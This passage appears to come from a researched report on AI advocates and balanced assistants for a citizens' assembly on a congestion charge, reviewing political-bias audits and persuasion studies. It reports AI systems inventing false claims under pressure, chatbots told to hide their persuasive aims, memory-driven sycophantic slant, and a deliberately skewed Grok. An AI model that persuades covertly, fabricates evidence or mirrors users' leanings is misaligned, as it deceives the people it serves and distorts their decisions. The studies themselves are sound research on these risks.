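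The agents also agreed too easily, ending every discussion as soon as the rules allowed. Anthis and colleagues therefore switched to dividing a fixed budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another. They gave each person's result a score based on how much of the budget matched what that person wanted. Suppose the nurse wants to spend 60% of the congestion charge's revenue on night buses, 20% on cycle lanes, 10% on help for shops and 10% on road repairs. If the group settles on 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, then 30% of the money would have to move to match the nurse's budget, so the nurse's score is 70.

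In nearly 6,000 budget discussions, agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state the person's preferences in numbers. Speaking later and running on Claude Opus 5 also increased their influence. In a repeat using only Google's Gemini models, final budgets scored 75.0 on average for the people represented in the discussion and 68.8 for people represented in other groups, so having an agent in the discussion added about 6 points. By the study's estimates, telling an agent to write 100 words per message instead of 5 added more than 3 points. A member who knew how to instruct an agent could therefore gain a real advantage over one who didn't.

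Anthis and colleagues then had 746 Americans try three ways of setting a budget for AI safety priorities. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined four AI agents in the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. They considered the first two methods about equally fair. The single AI decided on a budget instead of explaining the arguments, so it was not a balanced assistant of the kind an assembly might use. Each discussion also involved only one real person, so no one had to compromise with another person.

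People changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after joining the discussion and 13.9 after sending an agent. This small gap is consistent with one of the concerns raised in the study, that people who don't join the discussion have less chance to reconsider. One participant also felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

### The congestion charge on three lists

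The assembly could combine these methods. The organisers would give one AI the case for the charge and another the case against, preferably using different models. The AIs would write their cases separately, then work through the conflicts together as in Disagreement Resolution. Where they couldn't agree on a fact, they would name the evidence that would settle it and record their predictions. A human arbiter would rule on disputes about the test. The AIs would finish with a joint document like this one, which uses invented figures.

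| List | Example | What the members can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed facts | Buses would run four minutes faster, and a nurse on night shifts would have no bus to take | Use these as a starting point |
| Disputed facts | After a year, would shop takings be lower than in similar towns? The supporter predicts a fall of less than 2%, and the opponent more than 5% | Ask for a trial and decide in advance how to measure it |
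| Disputed values | Is a faster journey for bus passengers worth charging the nurse £5 a shift? | Discuss it and vote, or look for an exemption |

The lists could also sort disagreements by type. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of arguments about AI risk, separates disagreements over definitions, facts, causes and morals. For example, if the advocates disagree only because one of them counts cafés as shops, the members don't need a trial or a vote to settle it.

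The arbiter should also ask what each advocate would recommend if it turned out to be wrong about a disputed fact. If the opponent would still reject the charge after learning that the shops were fine, then its position doesn't depend on shop takings, just as Eve's doesn't depend on the cyberattack. The members could then discuss the nurse instead.

A debate would give the members less to work with than the three lists do, although the vote after it would produce a decision, which the lists don't. If the members voted 31 to 22 for the charge, the result wouldn't show whether the 22 doubted the predictions about shops and might be won over by a trial, or objected to charging the nurse and might be won over by an exemption.

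A balanced assistant could write a summary under the same three headings in a few seconds, but it would have to judge what both sides would accept. In the collaboration, an opponent has the chance to dispute each claim before it goes on the list of agreed facts. This check is worth little if the opponent gives in as easily as GPT-4o did, or if both advocates make the same mistake. The organisers could test it by giving the supporter a false figure, such as one of Oxfordshire's faulty footfall numbers, and seeing whether the opponent challenges it. None of the studies above gave people these lists to deliberate with, so it isn't known whether people would decide better with them than with a good summary.

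A disputed fact may also take longer to settle than the assembly's two weekends. Oxford's temporary charge lasted nearly a year, which might have been long enough to test rival predictions about shops if both sides had recorded them beforehand. They would also have needed to agree on who kept the data. The protocol that Mellers and colleagues recommend gives this job to the arbiter, but in Oxford the council that ran the charge also published the figures.

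## How balanced a single assistant can be

A balanced assistant could fill in the same three lists of agreed facts, disputed facts and disputed values, but its makers would first have to decide what "balanced" means, because people use the word in at least five ways. Suppose a member asks whether the area should introduce a congestion charge, and the assistant has the ten equally strong facts from the earlier example, six for the charge and four against it.

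| Meaning of balance | What the assistant answers |
|---|---|
| Equal space | Four facts for the charge and four against it, at the same length |
| Space in proportion to the evidence | All ten facts, and a remark that on the whole they favour the charge |
| Equal treatment of mirrored requests | Anything, as long as people who ask for the case for the charge and people who ask for the case against it get equally good help |
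| Refusal to take sides | How the charge would work, with no view on whether it is worth having |
| Seeming fair to all parties | Whichever version supporters and opponents approve of equally |

The first two contradict each other, because equal space produces the false balance that left the members at 0.50 instead of 0.73. The third doesn't limit how an assistant answers a neutral question, so it could write an excellent speech for either side and still tell everyone who simply asks that the charge is a good idea. The fifth, which is how Stray and colleagues define neutrality, depends on the audience. If opponents of the charge dislike hearing about faster buses, the assistant may have to play down something true.

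Allocating space in proportion to the evidence looks like the best of the five for questions of fact, but it can't determine how much space to give the nurse's £5.

### Why neutrality comes in degrees

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can be completely neutral about politics. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some people reject. The middle of the political spectrum is also a position. Staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger, so an assistant that won't discuss the charge helps those who want to leave the roads as they are. Nobody could confirm that an assistant was neutral, since its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden.

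The point about the middle applies mainly to an assistant that recommends a compromise, such as a £2.50 charge, and less to one that only sets out the options. But AI adds practical problems. Developers train models on text and human ratings that have their own leanings. Answers are also partly random, so a model that is neutral on average can still sometimes give a slanted answer.

Fisher and colleagues draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways for developers to approximate it.

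| Technique | Applied to the congestion charge | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | Users get no help, and refusing only one side's requests is itself a bias |
| Avoidance | It explains what a congestion charge is | The question goes unanswered |
| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out every reasonable view | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and weak ones may look as credible as strong ones |
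| Output transparency | It gives a one-sided answer and labels it as such | The label doesn't remove the answer's influence |
| Uniform neutrality | It gives the shopkeeper and the cyclist the same answer | The answer may suit neither, and may be slanted for both |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each member's own leaning | Members hear less from the other side |
| System transparency | Its maker publishes its known leanings | The leanings remain |
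| Neutrality through diversity | Members can consult several assistants with different leanings | The answers conflict and take longer to read |

Some of these are hardly balanced assistants. Reflective neutrality is difficult to tell apart from sycophancy, and neutrality through diversity is a panel of advocates made up of different companies' systems. Fisher and colleagues note that neutrality through diversity works only if users know each system's leanings. They suggest a "political nutrition label" that would list those leanings separately for, say, economic and social questions. They also note that most current models lean liberal, so an assembly that consulted chatbots from three companies might not get three different political perspectives.

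### How developers test their own models

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of mirrored prompts on 150 political topics. A pair might ask for a persuasive essay on the Democrats' approach to healthcare and another on the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low.

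In November 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Newer models have since replaced all six. The scores are also not quite comparable, because GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot), while the others had theirs. Anthropic had found that these instructions can make an appreciable difference.

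A model can pass this test by writing two equally one-sided essays. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other model, but did so in only 46% of its answers. Leaving them out is reasonable when the user has asked for a persuasive essay, but it means the score may be a better guide to whether one model could serve as two equal advocates than to whether it would make a balanced assistant. The test may also penalise a model for following the evidence, because if there really are six facts for the charge and only four against it, accurate essays for the two sides will differ in strength.

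OpenAI's test covers more kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other when the user hasn't asked for one side
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

The company wrote roughly 500 questions, covering 100 topics with five wordings each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while emotionally charged ones produced more, especially the liberal ones. A member who asks why the council is robbing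 nurses to please cyclists is therefore more likely to get a slanted answer than one who asks how the charge would affect shift workers.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. This figure is hard to interpret because most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics. If 1% of answers concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the answers about politics.

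Both companies used their own models as graders. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford who also advises Meta, objects in *AI's Political Architecture* (2025) that a model may be no better than a partisan at detecting its own bias, and that the public won't trust a company that evaluates its own models. He adds that AI graders' judgments about which answers are slanted often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

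Anthropic had anticipated part of this objection. Its grader placed two competitors slightly above its own models, and when the company tried GPT-5 as the grader on a smaller sample, the two graders agreed about individual pairs 92% of the time. Most pairs passed, however, which made agreement likely even by chance. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most on Llama 4, the lowest scorer, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted an answer that sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

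Using a rival company's model as the grader also can't rule out a bias that all the models share. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test with human graders, which would address Hall's objection better than using another AI grader.

### Asking the public

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models, then showed Americans pairs of answers without naming the models and asked them to judge the slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people. Both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. xAI's models ranked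 second for perceived left slant, although the company advertises its lack of bias, and Grok ranked first in a later run by Hall and his colleagues.

In one example, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the United States should abolish the death penalty, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. People rated this answer as left-leaning. A Google model gave strong arguments on both sides and added that the states remain divided.

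Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers higher in quality when people had judged them unslanted. Each party liked answers slanted its own way more than the other party did, but less than unslanted ones. This is encouraging for anyone building a balanced assistant, though people may also be quicker to call an answer slanted if they dislike it.

It also seems to conflict with research cited by Fisher and colleagues showing that people prefer models that reinforce their views. The setting may explain the difference. People in the survey compared finished answers to somebody else's question, whereas Song and colleagues' reinforcing chatbot agreed with things people had said to it.

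Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also found that when they instructed the models to be neutral, people saw less slant, particularly Republicans, and were more satisfied with the answers. The neutral answers used more words such as "complex", "balance" and "careful". An organiser could add the same instruction in a minute.

### Short answers and long essays

The Washington Post ran a simpler test in mid-2026, asking six models political questions and recording whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7% and gave both sides in the other 93%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets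 as a conservative chatbot, gave only left-leaning arguments half the time. The test used short answers, as Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* points out, and short answers leave little room for a second side.

Results differed for longer texts in Sweden. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) studied six models before the September 2026 election. They combined 97 policy proposals from popular online voting guides, and ten of their own, with 77 writing tasks such as speeches, policy briefs and social media posts. They worded each combination in neutral, favourable and unfavourable ways, for a total of 148,302 requests across the six models. An AI grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the texts on a scale from wholly in favour of the proposal to wholly against it. Bruinsma and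 colleagues have not yet finished checking these ratings against human judgments.

With the neutral wording, GPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals, more than any other model. Grok did so on only nine. Grok also took more conservative positions than the other models on migration, crime and gender. For example, it was the only model to lean clearly towards requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants.

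Grok's position could also depend on the task. Of its 77 texts on introducing a third legal gender, 11 were wholly in favour, 20 were wholly against and 25 were balanced. An organiser who tested it with one speech could have concluded that it was in favour, against or balanced.

The Swedish results also bear on whether one model can argue both sides. Every model complied at least 97% of the time when Bruinsma and colleagues asked for a text against a proposal, but compliance ranged from 83% to 93% when they asked for one in favour. If an assembly assigned both sides to one model, the supporter of the charge might therefore hedge more than the opponent.

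### When the assistant remembers the user

Most audits send questions straight to a model, without the past conversations that a regular user's chatbot can draw on. Researchers at Princeton instead recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. On each participant's account, ChatGPT answered the same election questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies, which were not told whether memory had been on, rated every answer on a seven-point scale from favouring the Democrats to favouring the Republicans.

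The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results in which ChatGPT's answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party when memory was on. If slant follows a bell curve, about 54% of answers with memory on would favour the user's side more than the typical answer without memory did, compared with 50% if memory had no effect. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

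The effect is small, and the study measured what memory adds, not how slanted ChatGPT was without it. Still, it gives organisers a reason to have the 53 members share one assistant with no memory of any of them. If members each used their own account, supporters and opponents of the charge might start the discussion with slightly different descriptions of it.

### Why the audits disagree

GPT looks like the most slanted model in some of these tests and the most balanced in another.

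| Test | What the model had to do | GPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | Help both sides equally | 89% even-handed | 97% even-handed | 96% even-handed |
| Survey of Americans (2025) | Answer a policy question | Most left slant | Least slant | Second-most left slant |
| Washington Post (2026) | Give a short answer | 80% left only | 7% left only | 40% left only |
| Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) | Write a longer text in Swedish | Balanced on 77 of 107 proposals | Balanced on 43 | Balanced on 9 |

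The tests used different versions of each model, but they also measured different kinds of balance. Grok can help both sides equally when they ask for help and still favour one side when nobody has asked it to take a side.

They also differed on where the centre was. American researchers usually compare models with the two main American parties, and a position that is left-wing in the United States may be ordinary in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues found that all six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, although none of the differences between parties was statistically significant.

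Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents this as a sign of moderation, but the measure would give much the same result for a model with no position. The voting guides recorded each party's view of a proposal as −2, −1, +1 or +2. A model that wrote balanced text would score 0 on every proposal, so its distance would be 1 from a party that always answered −1 or +1, and 2 from a party that always answered −2 or +2. It would score as closer to the first party without favouring that party's policies.

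The wording of the requests matters too. In the neutral version of one task, Bruinsma and colleagues ask for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which is close to asking for an essay in favour. With the neutral wording, no model wrote mostly negative text on any proposal. On the scale from −2 to +2, the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 for introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals are politically opposed. They even averaged +0.63 for immediate deportation for minor offences. Some of what looks like a political position is probably just compliance with the request.

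In a Danish study described in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave popular models a candidate test from the 2022 general election. The models came out centrist or left of centre, and all of them tended to favour certain parties when asked who to vote for. Yet ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate in the Princeton audit. OpenAI's instructions may discourage ChatGPT from making recommendations, or the model may respond differently to a questionnaire than to a voter's question.

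An organiser should therefore test the assistant on the job it will do. For the assembly, that means asking the members' own questions about the charge through the app they will use, rewording each question to lean first for the charge and then against it, and having supporters and opponents grade the answers without seeing each other's marks.

### Treating settled questions as open

An assistant can also score well for balance by presenting two sides where there is only one. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that this was for each person to decide. Hall uses this example to argue that developers need to test for accuracy as well as slant. Google soon fixed the answer, but the habit of giving false balance is hard to separate from the habit of presenting both sides, which earns high scores. In the Washington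 Post's test, Gemini was the most balanced model and the only one to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer new territory.

Fisher and colleagues turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions that they thought deserved a direct answer, and put them to several models. GPT-4o gave a direct answer 65% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 69% of its answers and avoided the question in another 17%. These are old models, and an AI grader labeled the answers, with human checkers agreeing with its labels only 75% of the time. Human rights are principles, not facts, so someone who thinks that even basic principles should stay open to debate could defend Claude's answers.

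The opposite mistake is to treat an open question as settled. An assistant that took Oxfordshire's footfall figures as established would have been confidently wrong. Hall thinks it is enormously difficult to decide when the evidence is strong enough to settle a question, and wants developers to publish how their models decide this.

An assistant that could tell perfectly which questions are open could still get facts wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study by Forum AI, which asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The study's headline figure, that 90% of election answers failed, combines accuracy, bias and choice of sources, so it doesn't show how many were slanted.

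### Slant that passes for balance

An assistant that people trust as neutral can mislead them much as a hidden advocate does, even if nobody intended the slant. A slight slant is very hard to notice from inside a conversation. The Princeton researchers needed repeated answers from 160 accounts to detect one. A member who asks about the charge once sees one answer, and can't compare it with the answer another member got or with others the assistant might have given.

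Asking users to rate the assistant's fairness catches only the slant they notice. People could spot what was missing from the Alibaba model's answer because most Americans have heard the arguments about the death penalty many times. They may be less familiar with the arguments about a local congestion charge. The assistant could give drivers and bus passengers equal space, describe both sides politely and call the question complex. If neither group has thought about night shifts, both may rate the answer as perfectly fair even though it leaves out the nurse who works nights.

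## Persuasion by open and hidden advocates

An assistant that leaves out the nurse does damage only if its answers change people's minds. Experiments in which one person talks with one chatbot show that chatbots often do this, even when people know the chatbot is arguing for one side.

### Many claims, some of them false

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. In a typical version, the chatbot moved them 9.4 points further than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

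The researchers randomly assigned each chatbot one of eight strategies. Presenting many facts and pieces of evidence was the most effective, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a chatbot told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than using no strategy. Tailoring the argument to the listener's views and background added less than half a point.

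Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When the researchers told the newer of two versions of GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. That means more than nine false claims per conversation instead of about two.

The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate evidence, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. In 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, David Rand, who worked on the study, suggests that a model pressed for more facts runs out of accurate ones and starts inventing them. If so, the side with the weaker case will run out first. In the earlier example, with six facts for the congestion charge and four against, a supporter who had to make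 ten points would invent four and an opponent would invent six.

Rand also worked on Hause Lin and colleagues' election experiments, published in *Nature* in December 2025. The chatbots were in effect open advocates because, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Even so, Waldron reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her two months before the 2024 election. Chatbots in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

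Rand explains the difference by saying that people respond less to new arguments when they have already heard many, and Americans knew both candidates very well. Smithsonian magazine reports shifts of roughly 10 to 14 points in a smaller American experiment on legalising psychedelics. People have probably heard fewer arguments about a local congestion charge than about Donald Trump, so their views on the charge may also shift more.

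In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those on the other side, although the researchers had told them to stay truthful. Two advocates can therefore differ in accuracy even with the same model and instructions.

### AI advocates against human ones

If the shopkeeper argues against the charge and an AI argues for it, the shopkeeper will probably lose. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and several kinds of people argue for the same British policies in text conversations.

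| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points | Human effect as a share of the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 | 36% |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 54% |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 | 56% |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 64% |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | 70% |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters did better than the AI's average.

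The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It replied at once with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

An assembly could therefore make the contest much fairer by giving the shopkeeper and the AI the same number of words and the same time to reply. A mild limit may not be enough. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy theories, telling the AI to be concise cut its side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 without detectably reducing its persuasiveness. The limit that brought the AI level with the debaters cut its output from roughly 1,900 words to 350 and reduced its effect by about 30%.

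Listeners can't be relied on to notice when an advocate makes things up. In the contest with the debaters, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

Most of the persuasion wears off. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4. This doesn't help an assembly that votes at the end of its second weekend, because the charge will still be in place after the members' opinions have drifted back.

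An AI that changes someone's opinion may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get them to sign a petition. The right information can still move people to act. When Hackenburg and colleagues' AI explained what a donation to Save the Children would achieve, people gave an average of about 21p more of a £1 bonus than a control group did. Professional canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p. Voting on a recommendation costs a member no money, so it is probably closer to stating an opinion than to donating.

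### Telling people what the chatbot wants

The experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gives the strongest evidence that disclosure weakens an advocate. Their chatbot used the fact-heavy strategy from the 2025 study, on 60 policies where persuasion had already worked well. Quoting the chatbot's instructions to participants cut the opinion shift from 12.6 points to 6.3. A label that only identified it as AI, which is the disclosure EU law now requires, made almost no difference.

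People who saw the instructions argued back more and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, though they weren't significantly angrier. They also thought less of the campaign behind it and supported stronger penalties against it. If the traders brought an advocate to the assembly, members might hold its methods against the traders.

The experiment doesn't establish that being open halves an advocate's influence, because it didn't compare a fully hidden advocate with an ordinary open one. All the participants learned that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, so even those who saw no notice had a strong hint about its purpose. The full notice also revealed that the chatbot had been told to conceal its goal, an instruction an ordinary open advocate wouldn't have.

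Other experiments suggest that openness alone weakens persuasion less. In *Just the Facts*, people's belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 9.1 points when they knew the AI would try to persuade them and by about 11 points when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had people choose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that promoted a random fifth of the catalogue. Without disclosure, 61.2% chose a promoted book. A warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced this to 55.5%, not a significant change.

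Neither experiment involved a contested policy, and people may be more suspicious of a political campaign than of a bookshop. Still, an advocate that introduces itself as the supporter of the charge would probably keep more than half of its influence.

Whether the lost influence is good depends on what the advocate was saying. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured opinions about policies, which have no agreed right answer. People who saw the chatbot's instructions may have dismissed useful information if its facts were sound, but their suspicion protected them if it was inventing evidence. The estimated effect of the disclosure was negative for all 60 policies, which is consistent with people discounting everything the chatbot told them, accurate or not. But the estimation method pulls the results for individual policies toward a common average, so it may hide real differences between them.

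Suspicion of bias can keep people from accepting accurate information. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics. The researchers told it to argue for the consensus among academic economists and not to fabricate evidence. People who thought it was politically biased were harder to persuade.

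Disclosure might have a benefit with two opposing advocates that it doesn't have with one. Suppose the supporter of the charge can move members 12 points and the opponent can move them 8. If disclosure halves both effects, the supporter's lead falls from 4 points to 2. Members would learn less from each advocate, but the difference in the advocates' persuasiveness would mislead them less.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect might weaken as people get used to such notices. A notice also depends on the honesty of whoever writes it, and a campaign could describe its advocate as a neutral guide.

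### Slant that nobody declares

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* that hidden advocates can persuade even people who would normally disagree with them.

In one experiment, 299 American Democrats and Republicans divided a city's spare funds among four services, then revised their budgets after discussing them with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly made the chatbot liberal, conservative or neutral. Democrats who got the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who got the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

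People who noticed the slant were influenced about as much as people who didn't, but this is only a correlation because the researchers couldn't assign noticing at random. Even the neutral chatbot moved members of both parties in a liberal direction when they asked about obscure policies that liberals tend to support. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, but the result shows that a balanced assistant can shift opinions without anyone intending it.

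An advocate that hides its slant is less persuasive and harder to notice. When Salvi and colleagues told their bookselling chatbot to conceal its intentions, 40.7% of people chose a promoted book, compared with 55.5% for the openly labelled version. Only 14.6% of the people the concealing version worked on reported any bias.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a hidden advocate. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some of them got a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation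 with one that openly argued against their view, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations. If the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden advocate would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point and the single conversation by 21.

The hidden advocate raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to create openings. When it raised the subject, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people it reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

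An assembly removes the first of these obstacles, because its members consult the assistant specifically about the charge. A side test by Velez and colleagues is closer to that situation. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented a favourable view of it or weighed the pros and cons. The slanted version moved people 0.168 standard deviations further in favour of social media than the balanced one. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101, or 60% of the original effect.

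Users of the hidden advocate were slightly more likely to call it biased, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Velez and colleagues think the risk of losing customers would discourage a company from deploying a hidden advocate. That risk gives less protection to 53 people who use whatever assistant the organisers supply for two weekends.

The members are also unlikely to learn from experience that the assistant is misleading them, because they won't find out what the charge does to shops until long after they have voted. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, when nobody told people the right answers afterwards, an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. When people did find out the right answer after each question, the assistant that was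 always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time and the one that was always right 67%.

### When one person hears both sides

Two opposing advocates, each this persuasive, might cancel each other out and leave people where they started. None of these persuasion trials gave the same person two open AI advocates for opposite sides of a political question. The debate experiments described earlier did let people hear both sides, but on questions of fact. People who heard debates about COVID-19 became about seven points more accurate, so the effects didn't simply cancel there.

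The most closely related persuasion trial is reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argue either for or against it. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The two groups rated the chatbot as about equally unbiased.

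People who had heard the case for the theory then had a second conversation, in which the AI corrected the false claims from the first. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation.

The first conversation may still have affected people's beliefs after the correction. People who heard only the case against the theory finished 12.1 points below their starting level, about six points lower than those who heard the case for it and then the correction. With the standard version of GPT-4o, the gap was nearly ten points. The comparison is rough because the correction addressed particular false claims rather than trying to make the whole case against the theory.

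The researchers also told people that the first chatbot had misled them, and people had good reason to believe it. An opposing advocate would lack this advantage, because in an assembly each advocate can accuse the other of lying. The correction always came second, so we can't tell from the experiment what would have happened in the reverse order. When the advocates disagree about whether the nurse should pay £5, there is no false claim to correct.

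### A captured assistant or a stronger advocate

A balanced assistant fails worst when a developer, a council or a hacker makes it favour one side. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That was too blatant to miss, but an assistant that slightly favoured one side when people asked about a disputed issue would be much harder to catch.

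A captured assistant would also push every member toward the same mistake. If 53 members each misread a different piece of evidence, many of their mistakes would cancel out when they vote, but a shared mistake would not. Suppose the members are evenly split, their views follow a bell curve, and the assistant moves each of them by the 0.168 standard deviations found in the social media test. Support would rise from 50% to about 57%, a gain of three or four votes.

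An assembly that judged its assistant by how far the two camps had come together could rate a captured assistant highly, because AI persuasion can reduce disagreement. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two experiments in which it reduced polarization. In the first, polarization fell by 20 percentage points and the effect lasted a month.

With open advocates, the equivalent danger is that one side's advocate is much more persuasive than the other's. Suppose the stronger advocate moves people by 0.36 standard deviations, as the open conversation about basic income did, and that opposing effects simply subtract. The stronger side then gains more than 0.168, the captured assistant's effect, only if its opponent is less than about 53% as persuasive.

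Two commercial models are unlikely to differ that much in persuasiveness. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the older version of GPT-4o moved people 8.6 points and the newer one 11.8, making the older version 73% as persuasive. By the same measure, elite debaters against an AI would also meet the threshold, professional canvassers would barely meet it, and ordinary members of the public, at 36%, would fall far short. An AI arguing for the council against a volunteer typing for the traders could therefore mislead the assembly more than a quietly slanted assistant would. The threshold is only a rough guide, because the calculation mixes different topics and doesn't account for what each side says about the other.

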